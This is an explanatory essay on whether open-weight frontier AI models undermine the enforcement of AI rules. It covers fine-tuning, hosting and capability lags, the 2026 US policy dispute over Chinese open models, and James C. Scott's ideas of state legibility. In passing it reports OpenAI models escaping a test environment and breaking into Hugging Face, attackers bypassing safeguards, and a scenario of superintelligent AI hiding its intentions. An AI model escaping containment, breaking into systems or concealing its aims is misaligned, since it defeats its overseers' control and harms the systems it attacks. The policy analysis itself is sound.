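# Open-weight frontier models and whether they make AI governance harder to enforce

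## What are open-weight frontier models, and what does it take to enforce rules on AI?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Several companies, many of them Chinese, now publish open-weight models that come close to the frontier, and anyone with the right hardware can run, change and share them. The most capable models remain hosted, which means users can reach them only through servers run by the developer or by a provider acting for it.

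The difference matters to governments because a company that controls the servers can watch how people use its model, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do this with copies on other people's machines. Publishing weights could make enforcement harder without making it impossible. Critics of open release tend to conflate the two when they infer that nobody can enforce AI rules once the weights are public. Distinguishing them requires some detail about how the models work, how strong the downloadable ones are, and what enforcing a rule involves.

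### Weights, fine-tuning, inference and distillation

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program sets out a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and the weights determine their results. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might follow.

To train a model, a developer starts with random weights and runs the program over a vast body of text. At each position the model gives some probability p to the token that really comes next, and the training software computes an error, or loss, L = −log p. The loss is near zero when p is high and grows large when p is low. The software then shifts every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

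w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and η sets the size of the step. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever grammar, facts and skills helped to predict the text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

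Fine-tuning applies the same kind of update to a finished model, using a much smaller set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model to draft contracts, and a hospital might fine-tune one to write up medical notes. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did, because most of the learning has already happened. The result, called a derivative, is a new model with slightly different weights.

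Inference means running the model. The weights stay fixed while the program computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This requires neither the training data nor any contact with the developer. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model offline, and companies called inference providers run models for paying customers.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The method needs only those outputs, so a competitor can distil a hosted model through ordinary paid access unless the host notices and stops it.

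### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access that developers can give outsiders. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people use it through a chat application or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model on those servers without giving them the weights. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current hosted model whose customers send and receive text but never hold the weights. It ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

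The developer of an open-weight model uploads the files to a model hub, usually Hugging Face. The Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro there in November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

A fully open-source model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights, under terms that let people use and alter all of it. One example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published in 2025. Such releases are rare among strong models. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that downloadable weights amount only to "open distribution", since outsiders still cannot see what a developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. He would reserve the word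 "open" for models that meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tooling and either the training data or an auditable account of it.

That standard seems fair for science, but enforcement depends more narrowly on whether people can get the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a person needs the data and code to rebuild a model from scratch, but only the weights to repurpose it. An open-weight model with secret training data and a restrictive licence therefore raises nearly the same enforcement problem as a fully open one.

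### Who publishes the strongest weights

Moonshot leads the field at the end of 2026. It released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July and those of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after it began selling access to K3.1 Pro on its own servers. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Only a fraction are active because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains 896 specialised blocks, and the network routes each token through only 16 of them, which saves computation but not storage. At four bits per weight, 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. K3.1 Pro is the same size.

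Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model of this class, on 1 December. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, it has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and needs at least four high-end data-centre chips, which puts it beyond ordinary home computers even though anyone can download it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, and in August Stanford HAI ranked it and Kimi K3 as the most powerful open-weight models up to then. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Other open-weight models include Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon (2026) reports 77.9% for K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo, 69.5% for GLM-5.3, 59.1% for Mistral Large 4 and 56.6% for Muse Spark Open. Amazon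 has an interest in that comparison, though it ranked a rival's model first.

DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention to Chinese open-weight models in January 2025. The company now offers V4.1 Flash, and the phone maker Xiaomi offers the MiMo-V2.6 series. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b earlier, in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires users to obey applicable law but does not list any forbidden purposes. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, subject to two commercial conditions. A firm that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence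 for K3's predecessor, K2, had only the naming condition. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the same two conditions as K3's for the newer model.

Meta has prohibited certain uses of its Llama models outright, including military use. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used the models anyway, and conclude that such licence terms are often hard to enforce. A licence gives the developer a claim against users who break its terms, but doesn't help the developer identify them.

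### How far the open models lag behind

Estimates of how far downloadable models lag behind hosted ones vary, but they fall well short of years. If the lag were that long, a government could concentrate on a few hosting companies and deal with downloadable models later.

| Who estimated it | When | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues | 2024 | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
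| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Prominent benchmarks | Less than one year |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure and uses the simplest method. It takes a model's score on an index whose scale stays the same over time, then finds the first day a publicly available hosted model had reached that score. On 3 December, the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

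The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different dates. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no stronger open-weight model had replaced it. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day and drops when a stronger open-weight model comes out. The February estimate from Bengio and colleagues also uses Epoch data from 2025, before any of the current leaders existed.

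The choice of test matters more. Amazon reports that K3.1 Pro beat the hosted flagships Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, but scored 35.7% to Astra's 67.9% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at a computer's command line. An index averages such results, so its ranking can differ greatly from the ranking on a single capability. Amazon also tested the models on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. K3.1 Pro scored 58.6% and Ergo 65.4%, against 85.3% for Opus 5.5 and 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a hosted model of the previous generation. Private tasks may give a more accurate picture because developers can tune a model towards well-known public tests, even unintentionally, but these tasks belong to Amazon, which has a competing model of its own.

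Cyber skills are a special case because a lag in them can reflect a developer's decision to hold them back, as well as inability. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre, the released model solves 81% of the problems on the company's internal test of cyber skills, while the unrestricted version solved 90.5%.

Users notice a smaller gap than the rankings suggest. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote, Kimi K3 came 22nd in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It was rated 1488, and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was rated 1527. On Arena's scale, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100.

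Raschka's series gives only weak support to the common claim that the gap is closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Ergo 175. The lag at launch has varied between roughly two and six months, with no clear direction. The Llama 3.1 figure is also well below the 5 to 22 months that Epoch reported in the same year, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. All these figures may understate the lag, because they count from a hosted model's public release, and laboratories may have had the same capability privately for some time before that.

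The lag therefore gives regulators advance notice. General abilities that appear first in a hosted model will probably be available for download within half a year, though the delay varies widely from one skill to another.

### The five tasks of enforcement

Suppose a law forbids using AI to break into other people's computers and requires developers to guard against such use. To enforce the law, an authority must identify the responsible party, observe what that party does, attribute a breach to it, impose a sanction and get the system corrected. Hosted models illustrate how each task works when users reach a model through a company.

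The developer responsible for a model is easy to identify. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.2, runs it as a service and sells access under its own name, so an authority knows whom to contact. Users are harder to identify, but a host can require them to say who they are. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI restricts the model to security customers it has approved, so it has a list of them.

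The company hosting a model does most of the observing. Bengio and colleagues describe what it can monitor: the hardware, the user's behaviour, the text going in and out, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The company can log what it finds, filter a reply or shut a session down. An authority sees much less of this directly and depends on reports, inspections and demands for records.

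Attribution links a particular harm to a particular act. If investigators find a malicious program on a hospital's network and suspect that someone wrote it with a hosted model, the host can search its logs for matching text and trace the request to an account. The authority must still decide how to divide the blame among a user who tricked the model, a business that built a careless product on it, and a developer that tested it too little. If the host kept its logs, they provide evidence for that decision.

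A sanction works only if its target has something to lose in a place where the authority has power. A hosting company has revenue, staff and servers, and it can in turn punish its users by closing their accounts. Stanford HAI recounts how the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. The order was a trade measure, and Stanford HAI mentions no breach behind it, so it shows the government's power over a hosting company more than how a government punishes violations. Landay takes the episode as a warning that people who rely on hosted models can lose them overnight in a dispute that has nothing to do with them.

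Correction means stopping the harmful behaviour. A host can tighten a filter or replace the weights on its own servers, and every user's next request then goes to the changed system without anyone having to install or agree to anything. The Commerce Department's order depended on the same central control, since one company could withdraw both models from everyone.

Enforcement against hosted models also has gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of leading models at a high rate. Landay notes that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, so an authority has to rely on what the company notices and chooses to disclose. Hosting works as a control only while the weights stay on the host's servers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the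 most capable attackers. A thief would have the model without the host's filters or logs, and the host could not correct that copy.

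## What is the argument that open weights make AI ungovernable, and who holds it?

A developer that publishes its weights gives away what a thief would otherwise have to steal. The ungovernability argument starts there. It has five premises:

1. Enforcement works through a party that can observe how people use a model, change the model and withdraw it.
2. Publishing the weights removes that party.
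3. Nobody can reverse publication.
4. Models near the frontier can do things that call for enforcement.
5. No other point of control is good enough.

If all five are true, rules on AI fail once the weights of a capable model are public.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, defend the first three premises at length. They write that a developer loses all of a host's powers over a copy once someone downloads it. The new holder can strip out the safeguards, merge the model with others or connect it to tools, then upload the result for other people to alter again. They add that safety tests of the original model don't carry over to its derivatives. Users may run derivatives that would have failed the same tests, and nobody has to check them first.

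Those who make this argument limit it to downloaded copies. Moonshot still serves Kimi K3 from its own machines, where it keeps all the usual controls, but it can't act on a copy running in someone else's data centre. It also remains a company that authorities can identify and locate. An authority with power over a developer could therefore punish it for publishing a model, but that wouldn't correct copies already downloaded.

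Whether premise 4 is true depends on the model and the date. A week after K3's launch, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint evaluation of its cyber skills, which they found significantly weaker than those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3 was therefore a poor example of a model that warrants enforcement, at least against hacking. Critics worried more about its successors. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that open-weight models would probably reach the level of Mythos within a year. Anthropic had at first held Mythos back from general release because of its hacking skill.

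People can accept the first four premises and reject the last. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### The weak form and the strong form

An authority can control a hosted model through its host and by other means, such as police work or supervision of the companies that sell computing power. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the authority has only those other means to control it. The weak form of the argument is that this leaves the authority with less control than it has over a hosted model. The strong form is that the remaining control is not enough.

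The weak form of the argument needs only the first four premises. Enforcement gets harder because it used to depend on a host, and there no longer is one. The problem lasts because nobody can recall the weights. If the developer could, an authority could order it to. The problem matters only if the model can do something dangerous, since an authority has little to enforce if a model can only summarise emails.

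This shows that an authority has lost a useful set of controls, but not that enforcement fails. The strong form of the argument also needs the claim that the remaining controls are inadequate. It is easy to assume that claim from the start. If premise 1 means that enforcement works *only* through a host, it already contains premise 5, and the argument is circular.

The standard for "good enough" should depend on the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers often get past the safeguards of hosted models, so hosted models would also count as ungovernable if the standard were stopping every misuse. Governments tolerate some fraud because they can catch many of the culprits afterwards and compensate victims, but they could not treat an engineered pandemic that way. The strong form of the argument is therefore most plausible for harms where one failure would be a catastrophe, and much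 less plausible for ordinary crime.

### The dispute of July and August 2026

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommended watching for changes, as Toh and Jain recount. The question reopened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on its own servers on 16 July 2026 with a promise to publish the weights on 27 July.

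On 20 July Axios reported, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), that officials might try to ban the most advanced Chinese models. Parts of the administration had earlier considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, and issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models. They had also considered making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, and using supply-chain powers against the models. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation stopped all four efforts, but some of them had since left.

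Two days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Axios had described such a listing as a way to cut off American access to the models. Stout (2026) disputes this in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, arguing that a listing restricts what Americans may export to a company but leaves them free to download a file the company has made public.

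The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories but signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

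The administration then backed off, at least for now. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising a New York Times account, reports that the options debated inside the White House included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the outcry, officials turned to making American models more competitive. The White House's framework for voluntary cooperation with AI developers left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A week later, MacCarthy (2026) objected to that exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

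### Where the participants stand

In a statement that Anthropic published, Amodei writes that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He thinks this applies wherever the model comes from.

But Amodei argues that banning their use by American companies would not address the danger, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would also do nothing about his greater fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Amodei would rather restrict chip sales, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, so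 he evidently believes that useful points of control remain. He also leaves premise 4 to those tests, which would measure whether a given open model is too dangerous.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The complaint has some merit, because if a developer could pass the tests only by showing that users can't remove the safeguards, the most capable models might have to stay closed. Weaker models could still be released openly, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

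The letter's signatories concede to critics that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because they think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open weights let many outside researchers find and fix flaws. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

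An incident the same month supports their point about defenders. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the model hub Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, the models' safeguards interfered, because an investigator has to submit the same malicious code that an attacker would. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The company used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

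This is good evidence that open weights help some defenders, but neither it nor the signatories show how an authority could find a modified copy or stop someone from using it. The signatories ask for protections tied to demonstrated harms without saying what those protections would be. Amodei also doubts that wide access necessarily favours defence. He writes that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against that weapon would take years even in the best case.

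Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, is more concerned with the drawbacks of regulation. After K3's launch he wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if the United States bogs itself down, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He supports what he calls permissionless innovation, with targeted measures against particular risks, and says the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate their open-source competition. His case rests partly on a fact that also troubles the critics, which is that American officials can't directly control what a Chinese laboratory publishes. He concludes that strict rules would mainly hold back American firms, but this doesn't settle what a government should do about a dangerous model that anyone can download.

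Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is neutral about open weights, although he doubts that they will last. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) he agrees that nobody can permanently secure a downloaded model against misuse. But he thinks campaigners should use their influence to prevent a danger only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking doesn't, because he expects governments to panic and ban open-weight AI after the first few billion dollars of damage. He says much the same about bioterrorism, but with less confidence, because attacks are so rare that AI could improve enormously between one attempt and the next. He also expects some warning because closed models are ahead of open ones.

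Premise 3 is the weak point in this plan. A ban passed after a disaster could stop new releases, but the model that did the damage would still be on people's machines. Alexander's approach works best if early disasters come from models much weaker than those governments most need to stop, as he predicts they will.

He also reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and that he knows of none that focuses mainly on opposing open weights. A possible exception is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and who some commentators say has called for a ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang reject a policy of no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They propose keeping "weaponizable" AI systems from rogue actors, much as great powers have denied fissile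 material and chemical weapons to terrorists. A government could hardly do that while developers published the weights of such systems, so the proposal implies a limit on open release, but only above some level of capability.

*AISN #78*, from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, is similarly restrained. It responds to the industry letter by arguing that malicious users can alter open models to bypass safeguards and that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders, but it does not demand a ban. The report that Hendrycks wants to outlaw all open weights is unconfirmed.

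Mowshowitz comes closest to the strong form of the argument. He writes that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", because users can easily remove whatever restrictions a developer builds in. Once sufficiently advanced models are public, he argues, humans will either lose control to AI or keep it by other means, which at best would involve some degree of mass surveillance. On this view, a state could still enforce its rules, but with a terrible loss of freedom. This differs from claiming that enforcement would fail, though it may be just as strong a reason not to publish the models. He also quotes the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who says that nobody is trying to ban open source and that states won't tolerate certain risks in open models.

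### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted models, and both were planning to go public, so a free rival threatens them directly. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed some way of banning open-source models every three to five months. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. Amodei's denial doesn't fully answer the report, since a company can oppose a ban on all open weights while seeking limits on particular Chinese firms. OpenAI signed the letter and told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was no argument against openness (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

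Companies that support open weights also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. When models are cheap or free, customers have more to spend on the hardware that runs them. The Center for AI Safety notes that several signatories also use Chinese open-weight models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the fight was mostly about money and market power.

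These interests make some of the admissions more believable. Amodei rejects a ban even though he acknowledges that it would protect American AI companies from competition. The signatories grant that modified copies are hard to trace, although they benefit from open weights. So premises 2 and 3 have support from companies that would find it convenient to deny them.

### Complaints that travel with the argument

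Much of what American officials said in July was about copying, competition and Chinese influence, which have little to do with whether open weights make AI ungovernable. If Moonshot had kept K3 on its own servers, it would still be accused of copying Anthropic's model, and American laboratories would still face a cheap competitor, but there would be no downloaded copies for authorities to control. Copies of an equally capable model published by an American non-profit would be just as hard to control as K3's, though nobody would complain of Chinese influence.

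The distillation complaint concerns how a developer built its model. Stout points out that the government accused Moonshot of fraudulently accessing an American company's API and using export-controlled chips, neither of which depends on publishing weights. He thinks the company that runs the API is best placed to stop such copying, because it can see accounts, payments and query patterns. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that Anthropic's policy on distillation would target Chinese models while sparing open ones from elsewhere. That may be a fair criticism of the distillation policy, but Amodei wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whatever its country of origin.

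Worries about Chinese influence include hidden backdoors and data flowing to China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. An American company that runs K3 on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to China, but this wouldn't protect it from a backdoor in the weights.

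The Chinese government may also have an enforcement problem, since it can't recall published weights any more than the US government can. According to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and one option was to bar public release.

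Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, he argued, they slow AI progress by discouraging investment in frontier models. He also wrote that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Lambert (2026) writes in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that Ball personally supports open models, so the remark was more an economic forecast than a call for prohibition.

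Stout thinks Ball's forecast is wrong. He argues that private companies and volunteers already give away open-source software, and that the free operating system Linux became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Even if Ball is right, his forecast is hard to reconcile with the ungovernability argument, because a state that provided everyone's AI would host it and could read the logs or switch off the service.

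According to *Moonshot's Red Queen* (2026), an essay on K3's release, Ball also compares people who would prefer AI to be ungovernable to the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James C. Scott says these peoples moved to the hills to escape lowland states. Someone who would prefer AI to be ungovernable could accept all five premises and welcome the conclusion.

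## What do James C. Scott's ideas about state legibility add to the argument?

Ball's comparison with Zomia draws on the work of James C. Scott, a Yale professor who asked why states have always seemed hostile to people who move around, such as nomads, runaway slaves and hill farmers. He concluded that officials struggle to tax, conscript or police people they cannot find and count. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes officials' efforts to find and count people, and *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) describes how people evaded them.

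Neither book is about AI, but both are relevant to two premises of the ungovernability argument: that enforcement works through a host, and that no other point of control is good enough. Scott's history suggests why authorities rely so heavily on companies that keep records, and it shows what states have done when nobody kept them.

### How officials make a society legible

Scott calls a society legible when officials can identify, count and compare the people and things in it. Premodern states could do little of this. Villagers knew who farmed which field and what it yielded, but every district had its own names, measures and customs, so nobody in the capital could add the information up.

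Permanent surnames solved part of the problem. Neighbours can manage with first names and nicknames, but a visiting tax collector needs a name that will identify the same person in next year's roll. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) draws on Scott to describe how China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames from the fourth century BC and colonial powers later imposed them on their subjects.

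Cadastral maps showed each plot of land and named whoever owed tax on it. Several households often had overlapping rights to one field, and a surveyor who wrote down a single owner left the others out. Scott argues that because the state gave these maps the force of law, officials created a new system of ownership while recording the old one.

Seventeenth-century France had no such records for most of its land. Many people didn't pay the main land tax, and no community paid more than a third of what it owed. The crown made up the difference by selling offices, extracting forced loans and quartering soldiers in towns, often ruining the towns that housed them. It could still raise money, but it couldn't match the burden to what people could afford.

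Scott's best-known example is the scientific forest, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed from about 1765. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one colour for each size of tree. They put a nail of the right colour in every tree, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size they had passed. Foresters could combine such counts with tables giving the volume of a standard tree to estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest without leaving the office.

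They then remade the forest to fit the tables. Workers cleared the underbrush and planted straight rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce, all the same age. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines the old woods had provided, but the first crop of timber was excellent. Since a crop could take eighty years to mature, the damage became obvious only with the second crop. The soil had thinned, storms felled whole stands and pests multiplied. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent.

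The foresters had left out everything that didn't bear directly on timber, including much of what kept the trees alive. Scott thinks planners do the same with people. He uses the Greek word mētis for practical knowledge that comes only from experience and nobody can fully write down. Workers can nearly stop a factory by strictly following every rule, because production depends on habits and improvisations that aren't in the rules.

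Scott argues that such planning ends in disaster when four conditions occur together. The first is that officials have simplified society enough to reorganise it. The second is a "high-modernist" ideology, an uncritical faith that experts can redesign life on scientific lines. The third is an authoritarian state willing to force the plan through, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist. Soviet collectivisation met all four conditions, whereas a register of companies or models meets at most the first. Scott also denies that his book is a case against the state as such.

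### How hill peoples kept out of reach

Scott asks readers to imagine designing a society that no state could absorb, and says the result would look much like Zomia. The designer would first choose steep country. The kingdoms of Southeast Asia lived on irrigated rice from the valleys, and their armies went hungry in the sparsely populated hills. Scott calls this obstacle the friction of terrain.

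Hill farmers could also move. Many practised shifting cultivation, clearing a patch of forest, farming it for a while and then clearing another. A single household might tend sixty or more kinds of plant that ripened at different times, so a tax collector could hardly list the crops, let alone assess them. Roots and tubers were even harder to tax. A ripe sweet potato or cassava root can stay in the ground for up to two years, and anyone who wants to confiscate the crop has to dig it up piece by piece. In the 1980s, when Burma's military government imposed confiscatory prices on the crops it recommended, many peasants secretly planted sweet potatoes, which it had forbidden.

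The most extreme case in the book is the Karen villagers who fled the Burmese army. Their home villages had fifteen to twenty-five households, but in hiding they split into groups of seven or fewer, and sometimes into single families. They planted small, scattered plots that soldiers might overlook. They gave up most of their schooling, trade and religious life, and a lone family was exposed to hunger, illness and raids. Scott thinks people could live like this only for short periods.

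Scott sees hill peoples' way of life largely as a political choice made in response to lowland states, whereas historians had often treated these peoples as leftovers from an earlier stage of civilisation. But he doesn't claim that they cut themselves off. Virtually all of them traded with the lowlands, selling goods such as pepper, cotton and opium.

### From registers and hills to servers and downloads

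Hadfield applies legibility to frontier models. She argues that governments can't regulate what they can't see, and that a few private companies hold most of the knowledge about these models. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register. Before deploying a frontier model in a country, a developer would have to tell the government how much data and computing power went into it, how many parameters it has, where the data came from, how the company tested it and what it knows about the risks. The government would keep the disclosures confidential. A developer wouldn't have to meet any safety standard, but would face penalties for leaving things out or lying.

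Customers would do much of the enforcing. A business that bought access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, much as an employer checks that a new recruit is allowed to work, and the business's software might repeat the check with every request. If the government suspended a registration, law-abiding customers would have to stop using the model, so the register would also give the government power over foreign developers who wanted to sell in the country.

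The proposal suits a hosted model better than a downloaded one. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the register before running downloaded weights for its own purposes. She could treat this as a side issue because she assumed open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4, and so below the frontier. Kimi K3 has made that assumption out of date, and Stanford HAI reported in August that its index of AI progress showed the US-China performance gap narrowing to a few percent. An off-switch that relies on telling customers to stop would still work on banks and hospitals, which could lose their licences, but not on a criminal who already had the files.

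The comparison between a register of AI models and registers of land and names therefore has a published source, but comparing downloaded weights with the hills goes further than Scott or Hadfield did. Ball's remark about Zomia is close, but it concerned people who would like AI to be ungovernable, not the weights. In the table below, "extension" marks an inference from Scott's work.

| In Scott's account | In AI | Who makes the comparison |
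|---|---|---|
| Registers of names and land | A register of frontier models and their developers | Hadfield |
| A surveyed field with a known owner and a visible crop | A hosted model with user accounts and logs | Extension |
| Hills that soldiers and tax collectors struggle to reach | Private machines that the developer can't monitor | Extension, close to Ball's remark |
| Farmers who move on and split into small groups | Copies that people pass on and run elsewhere | Extension |
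| Dozens of crops, some of them underground | Derivatives that people fine-tune, merge and rename | Extension |

Scott's idea of legibility helps explain why hosting matters so much to enforcement. A hosting company does for an AI authority roughly what surveyors did for a king, because its accounts and logs form a record that an outsider can search. That record doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model at home.

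Records can mislead the people who keep them. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, argues that technology companies misread their users much as states misread their subjects. He cites a 2019 Pew survey in which only 13% of Facebook users said the company's advertising categories described them very accurately. Another 27% felt misrepresented, and Facebook had put 11% in no category. A host's logs are similarly limited, because they can show that an account asked for code to probe a hospital's network, but not whether the account's owner was hired to protect the hospital or wants to rob it.

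### Lessig's argument about open code

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a closely related argument about ordinary software, without drawing on Scott. In *The Limits in Open Code* (1999), he argues that software limits what people can do online, much as laws do, so a government can control behaviour by requiring software companies to build its rules into their products. This works well with closed code, because users can't easily find or remove the rule. When the code is open, programmers can find the rule and substitute a version without it. Lessig concludes that governments lose power to regulate as more of the software people use becomes open.

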